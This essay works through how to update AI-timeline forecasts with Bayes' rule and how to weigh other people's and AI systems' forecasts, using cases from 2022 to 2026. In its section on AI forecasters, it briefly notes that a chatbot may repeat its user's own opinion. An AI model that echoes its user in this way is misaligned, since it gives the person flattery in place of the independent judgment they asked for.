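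Some of these forecasters may have been slow to change their minds, but a large move is not enough to prove it. David Johnston moved his date from 2034 to 2026 after Gato. Suppose he had thought there was an even chance that someone would soon try to combine the required skills, giving a date of 2026, or that nobody would try until much later, giving 2042. His average date would have been 2034. News that someone had tried would make it eight years earlier, and news that the field had lost interest would make it eight years later, so he could not have known in advance which way he would move. The 2042 date in this example is invented, but the example shows how a forecaster can move a long way without having been slow. Johnston also deferred somewhat to the other forecasters, who actually were at 2042 before Gato, and this may well have made him slower.

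A run of changes in one direction is better evidence that a forecaster is updating too slowly. According to a history that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, Eli Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. In 2021 he had discounted short timelines because he thought that people interested in AI safety were biased towards them. But anyone who expected the run to continue would have been wrong, because his median then moved later, to 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November.

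Medians can mislead here because the averaging rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, no matter how many years have already passed without it. The median is then always about 13.5 years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. A critic could predict this movement almost every time, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A better test is whether the probability of AGI *by a fixed year* keeps moving in the same direction.

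### When to widen the intervals and when to replace the model

One miss is usually a poor reason to change a forecasting method, because even good 90% intervals miss one outcome in ten. But they would miss four or more of ten unrelated outcomes only about 1 time in 80, so after four misses, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If two of those outcomes were above their intervals and two below, the forecaster should widen the intervals. If all four were above, the forecaster is probably overlooking something that pushes results up, and wider intervals would only partly correct for it.

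Christiano expected that a gold medal would lead him to widen his confidence intervals as well as change his probabilities. He thought he understood the subject well enough that a gold should surprise him, so it would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general.

How a result comes about can also expose a flaw in the forecaster's model. Christiano's main worry was that a traditional theorem-proving program would win gold in a year when four solved problems were enough. Instead, language models won it by solving five problems and writing ordinary proofs. He should therefore change his view of what language models can do, even though he was right to doubt that they could solve a hard and unusual combinatorics problem.

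A result that is very improbable under a model can cast doubt on the model. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a model is sound. A certain result has a 4% chance if the model is sound and a 40% chance if it is badly wrong. The likelihood ratio is 10, so when the result happens, the odds that the model is badly wrong rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34%. The forecaster should now give substantial weight to other methods, rather than keep the model and just adjust its inputs until they fit the result.

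New data should reduce uncertainty on average, but a single result can increase it. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of slow progress could leave it less sure about when AI will automate coding, because it would spread the remaining probability over more years.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its timelines in 2026

Lifland and his colleague Kokotajlo revised their forecasts three times between April and November:

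| Month | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | Coding agents had improved faster than expected |
| August | Slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence | New forecasting methods and better evidence |
| November | A superhuman AI researcher became likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing |

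Automated coding here means that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than work without it.

Part of the April change came from measurements. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long the tasks AI can handle must be for coding to be automated, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. According to the AI Futures Project, he did this because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date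 forward by about six months. Such impressions can be good evidence, but Carlsmith's warning about gut reactions applies most to them.

By August the group had doubts about relying on task length at all. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what task length corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite length would be enough. The group added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their software engineers.

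The November change was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4%. In August he had thought there was a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now everyone in the group thought that one would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

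The group used two methods rather than relying on one repaired model. They extended several simple trends, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their old model that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a much smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. The filtered result deserves less weight than the simple trends, because it comes from the few runs that happened to fit a result to which the model had given a very low probability. The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The evidence was also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace was only 1.3 times the old one. AI's contribution would then be about 1.2 times, which would be much less surprising.

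Critics disagreed about whether the group had moved too late or too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that many of that month's changes looked like people correcting an earlier failure to update. He asked what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. He also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

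Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's report was evidence only about the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines think that AI could automate AI research and still need years to master other work, for example because it must collect data outside the laboratory. METR's result is about equally likely whether or not they are right, so its likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1. This is a strong objection to moving the forecast date for superintelligence earlier by as much as the date for automated AI research. It is weaker against people who already expected automated research to lead quickly to superintelligence, because for them an earlier date for automated research implies an earlier date for superintelligence.

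Other data pointed the opposite way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real research work is messier than benchmark tasks, but one this large is a good reason not to treat METR's report as the only new evidence.

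The November forecast also implies that the group should change its mind as 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher. Someone who gives a 60% chance of one arriving during 2027, spread evenly over the year, should lower that to about 43% if none has arrived by the end of June.

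## Changing your mind because of someone else's surprising forecast

Another person's forecast is evidence, and Bayes' rule applies to it as it does to an Olympiad result. How much it should change your mind depends on how much more likely that person would be to give this number if the event were coming than if it were not. A pundit who predicts a crash every year would do so in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prediction shouldn't change anyone's mind.

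### One surprising number, worked through

Ana and Ben, the two invented forecasters, both start with a 20% chance that the May 2028 count of US customer service representatives will be below 2 million. Ana interviews call-centre managers, learns that they plan to keep hiring, and lowers her estimate to 5%. Ben looks at how many companies have signed contracts for AI agents and raises his to 60%. They then tell each other their numbers but not their reasons.

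Ana can work out how strong Ben's evidence must be. He went from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 3 to 2, so his likelihood ratio is 1.5 / 0.25, or 6. If he reasons well, he was six times as likely to end up at 60% if the count is going to be that low as if it isn't, say 12% against 2%. Her own evidence took her from 1 to 4 to 1 to 19, a ratio of 4/19. Suppose the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that for a given outcome, what the managers said has no bearing on what the contracts show. She can then multiply:

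1/4 × 4/19 × 6 = 6/19

Odds of 6 to 19 are a probability of 24%, and Ben gets the same answer if he does the same sum.

If Ben had already talked to the same managers, his 60% would include everything Ana knows, and she should adopt it, because multiplying would count the interviews twice. The right answer could therefore be 24% or 60%, and asking Ben whether he has spoken to any managers will help Ana more than a better formula would.

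Ben could also just be wrong. Suppose Ana thinks one in five of his forecasts is noise, a number unrelated to the outcome, and that noise lands near 60% a tenth of the time. By her lights, a sound forecast had only a 2.5% chance of landing there (0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2%). Noise and a sound forecast were then equally likely to produce his number, because 0.2 × 10% and 0.8 × 2.5% are both 2%. So she should now give noise a 50% chance and move to

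0.5 × 24% + 0.5 × 5% = 14.5%

Ben's number raised her estimate of the event, but it also raised her estimate that he was talking nonsense, from 20% to 50%.

### Averaging or multiplying

Most people would split the difference between 5% and 60% and say 32.5%. Averaging the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 22%. That is close to the 24% from multiplying only because Ana's and Ben's evidence nearly cancels out. With two people, multiplying moves the combined forecast exactly twice as far from their base rate on the log-odds scale as averaging does, but here both moves are small.

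Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept Bayes' rule as the correct standard but think it asks too much of people. Someone with two colleagues, who each forecast two yes-or-no events in steps of 10 percentage points, would need probabilities for more than 300,000 combinations. Their shortcut, which they call Upco, multiplies the two people's odds. For probabilities p and q it gives

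p × q / (p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q))

This matches Bayes' rule if, for example, the chance of hearing q is proportional to q when the event is coming and to 1 − q when it is not. A report of 50% then provides no evidence either way. For Ana and Ben that is the wrong break-even point, because they both started from 20%, and the plain formula counts the low base rate twice. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by moving the break-even point to the shared base rate:

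| Method | Ana 5%, Ben 60% | Both 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 32.5% | 60% |
| Average of log-odds | 22% | 60% |
| Upco, break-even at 50% | 7% | 69% |
| Upco, break-even at 20% | 24% | 90% |

The methods differ most in the last column. If two people start at 20% and each finds separate evidence that takes them to 60%, they should end up well above 60% after sharing their forecasts, which no average can produce. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of two spectators who are each 80% sure that the same horse won a race, and who should both become surer when they compare notes. The result of simple averaging also depends on the order of conversations. A person at 30% who meets someone at 50% and then someone at 80% ends up at 60%, but meeting them in the reverse order leads to 52.5%.

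Ana can also use the break-even point to correct for a known bias. If Ben is so keen on AI that he says 40% when he has no evidence, his 60% has a likelihood ratio of only 2.25, and Ana should move to about 11%.

*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a proof that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds another person's evidence to your own. Ana wants this only if the other person's evidence is separate from hers, because any overlap would be counted twice.

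### Aumann's theorem

In theory, Ana and Ben should not be able to keep disagreeing for long. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

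To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that Ana's forecast is 5% and Ben's is 60%. Imagine an outsider who shares their prior but knows only what is common knowledge between them. The outsider can't tell which private evidence Ana has, but every possibility would put her at 5%, so the outsider's average over them must also be 5%. The same argument about Ben puts the outsider at 60%. The outsider can't be at both, so Ana's and Ben's forecasts can't differ if they are common knowledge.

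Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. One person sees it land heads once and gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss, while the other sees it land tails once and says 1/3. When they exchange numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But the same two numbers could come from four tosses each, with the first person seeing three heads and the second seeing one. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, each may lean towards their own estimate, and they may need several rounds to agree.

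Real arguments about AI rarely meet the conditions. Aumann gives a case in which two people know each other's forecasts and still differ, because one isn't sure that the other knows. A post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, raises the question of how often a conversation reaches a point where everyone is sure that nobody has changed their mind since last speaking. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* adds that the proof requires people to share a prior and to know that they share it.

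Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, think most of these gaps matter little. Being nearly sure of the other person's opinion is almost as good as being certain, and the reasoners can have many biases as long as they try to correct for them. Cowen and Hanson think the shared prior is the assumption that matters. They suspect that people have priors that favour themselves, and cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

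They also offer a test. If Ana and Ben are honest and share a prior, Ana should not be able to predict whether Ben's next forecast will be above or below her last one. People who argue about AI fail this test. Anyone who follows the arguments can predict which side of the superforecasters Yudkowsky will be on next year, and few participants in the 2022 extinction tournament changed their minds. Aumann thought such cases might count against the idea that rational people share a prior, but he noted that people who respect each other may also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic bias.

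### Equally informed people who disagree

Philosophers have focused on a harder case, in which two equally competent people have the same evidence and still disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement describes four main positions.

According to the equal weight view, when two equally capable people disagree, each should take the other's opinion as seriously as their own. In the usual example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43 and the other gets $45, so both should now consider the two answers about equally likely. They should not settle on $44, which neither calculation supports. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that a person may keep their belief, perhaps because they have an insight they can't put into words. But the other person may also have such an insight.

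In Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view, how someone should respond to disagreement depends on how well supported their belief was to begin with. If a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, the best explanation is that something is wrong with the colleague. In Thomas Kelly's total evidence view, the original evidence still counts after people learn each other's opinions. If that evidence supports a forecast of 30%, and two people misread it as supporting 70% and 90%, agreeing on 80% does not make them reasonable.

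Giving the other person's forecast the same weight as your own seems the best default for forecasts about AI, since nobody's date for AGI is as certain as 2 + 2 = 4. Kelly is right that 80% would be a bad forecast, but neither person in his example can tell that they have misread the evidence. Ord similarly argues for broad timelines on the grounds that many well-informed people disagree.

How people should combine their forecasts also depends on how much evidence they share. If Ana and Ben have read the same report and both arrive at 60%, their agreement suggests that neither made a mistake, but it gives them no new evidence about call centres, so they should stay near 60% and not jump to 90%. Averaging suits people who judge the same evidence differently and multiplying suits people with different evidence, though most real pairs are somewhere in between.

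### What to check before moving

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, asked how a novice can choose between experts. He suggested looking at their arguments, who else agrees, their credentials, their interests and their past record. For a surprising forecast about AI, these checks matter most:

- Has this person made scored forecasts on similar questions? If not, the chance of noise should be higher.
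- What do they gain by saying it? A chief executive who is raising money would probably promise fast progress whether or not it was coming.
- Where did they get it? Five people who have read the same leaked benchmark score may amount to little more than one source. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that if five people's opinions are worth only three independent ones, each should get a weight of 3/5, used as an exponent.
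- Will they bet, and at what odds? As with any bet, an acceptance reveals more than a refusal.
- Did the forecast reach you *because* it was extreme?

The last check is easy to forget, and it can show that a surprising forecast is almost no evidence at all. Suppose a newspaper asks 100 forecasters, each as good as Ben and with separate evidence, and prints only the most alarming answer. Even if the count is not going to fall below 2 million, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will say 60%. If the count is going to fall below 2 million, the chance is almost 100%. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 6 to about 1.15, and Ana should move from 5% to less than 6%.

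People who take other forecasts into account can also mislead their readers. If Ana moves to 24% and publishes only that, a reader who combines it with Ben's 60% will count Ben's evidence twice. She can avoid this by publishing her original 5% as well.

### Should people defer to Yudkowsky?

In 2022 Yudkowsky began writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and some readers were frightened largely because he was. Garfinkel (2022), an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

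Garfinkel offered six examples, which he said were cherry-picked. Two are fairly clear misses. In the late 1990s, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a third example, from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement building an AI that would suddenly remake the world with little computing power. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had twice greatly overestimated the strength of arguments for AI risk, and that he had never publicly come to terms with this record.

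Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that others have cleaner records mostly because they never made big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he wanted readers to correct for that and then give Yudkowsky's worldview a lot of weight, because he saw the main use of deferring as learning which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas is different from giving accurate probabilities. He said most people in the discussion already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

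Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, showed why the probability matters. Someone who gives AI doom a 99.99% chance should think that work to prevent extinction by pandemics has a ten-thousandth of its apparent value, because humanity would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving AI to benefit from it. Someone who gives doom a 50% chance should think the work has half its apparent value. Ngo replied that a sensible funder would divide money among several worldviews, and that the split would not depend much on anyone's exact probability. But the funder still has to decide how much to give each worldview, and a record of overconfidence is surely relevant to that decision.

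Garfinkel seems right about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's probability of doom, and Ngo seems right about his arguments, which readers can judge without trusting him at all. How far Yudkowsky's forecast should move someone depends on how likely he would be to announce near-certain doom if it were *not* coming. Suppose he would do so with 95% probability if doom were coming and 70% if it weren't. Someone who starts at 5% should then move to only 6.7%. If the 70% were 20% instead, the same person should move to 20%. The nanotechnology episode suggests that the chance of a false alarm isn't tiny, but a cherry-picked list can't show whether it is 20% or 70%. Garfinkel later accepted that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it. The one bit of credit that Yudkowsky has since won from Christiano over the Olympiad counts slightly in his favor.

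### AI systems as forecasters

Ana can now get a second opinion from an AI instead of from Ben. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander reports paying $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources.

AI systems now forecast well on ordinary questions. In a spring 2026 comparison by Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, which could be luck. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the institute had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the site's summer tournament, but AFP reported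 in October that AI systems had taken the top two places.

On a question like the number of customer service representatives, Ana should therefore treat an AI forecast much as she would one from a skilled stranger. She should ask for it without mentioning her own 5%, because a chatbot may repeat its user's opinion.

A second AI system's agreement may add very little support for a forecast. Alexander asked two companies' systems whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, and they gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%. An AI forecaster is usually a leading general-purpose model plus a program that guides its research. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers about a fall 2025 tournament and described a field in which everyone was using such models. Systems that are built on the same few models and read the same websites will tend to make the same mistakes. A human superforecaster answered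 5–10%, which was probably better confirmation of the first system's forecast than the second system's answer.

Correlated errors can greatly reduce how much a second forecast should move Ana. Suppose two systems both go from the 20% base rate to 60%, on evidence that Ana doesn't have. If they were independent, she should multiply her odds by 6 twice, which moves her from 5% to 65%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier formula for correlated questions makes them worth about 1.1 independent sources. She should then multiply her odds by 6 to the power of 1.1, which moves her to about 28%, only slightly above the 24% she would reach with one system.

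An AI system may also rely on the same source as Ana. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says that nobody has established whether the top systems on ForecastBench make their own forecasts or repackage prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to say this, but the worry is fair. If Ana has already looked at the market, a system that copies the market gives her no new information.

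### Long and conditional questions

The evidence that AI systems forecast well comes almost entirely from questions that resolve within weeks or months. A system can join ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts. No AI system has a record on questions that take 15 years to resolve. Good Judgment also argues that even ForecastBench's harder questions, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike the unprecedented situations its clients ask about.

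Alexander ran into this problem when he asked about a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The two systems gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. His movement had recently put its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He decided the question was too unusual for the systems to be reliable, but admitted that this was "a bad look", since he was rejecting them the first time they challenged his worldview.

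Alexander's reason is still a good one. A system that relies on past cases will give a low probability to almost anything unprecedented. Suppose it had a 90% chance of forecasting 2% or less if no treaty was coming, and a 60% chance if one was. Someone who thought a treaty was 10% likely should then lower their estimate only to about 7% after seeing such a forecast. But Alexander gave his reason after seeing the answer. He would have been more convincing if he had decided beforehand how much to trust the systems on such questions. He would then also have had to discount a forecast of 40%, which he would have welcomed.

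Even if governments sign the treaty and someone can score a conditional forecast of AI accidents under it, the result doesn't show the treaty's effect. Governments might sign only after a frightening near miss, so accidents could be more common in futures with a treaty even if the treaty prevents some of them. Alexander points out that a user can ask an AI system directly about the effect of a treaty, without having to guard against traders who exploit the wording. The answer may well be thoughtful, but nobody can grade it, because nobody can observe the same decade both with and without the treaty. The user can instead ask the system what it expects to see along the way, such as formal talks by the end of 2027, and score that.
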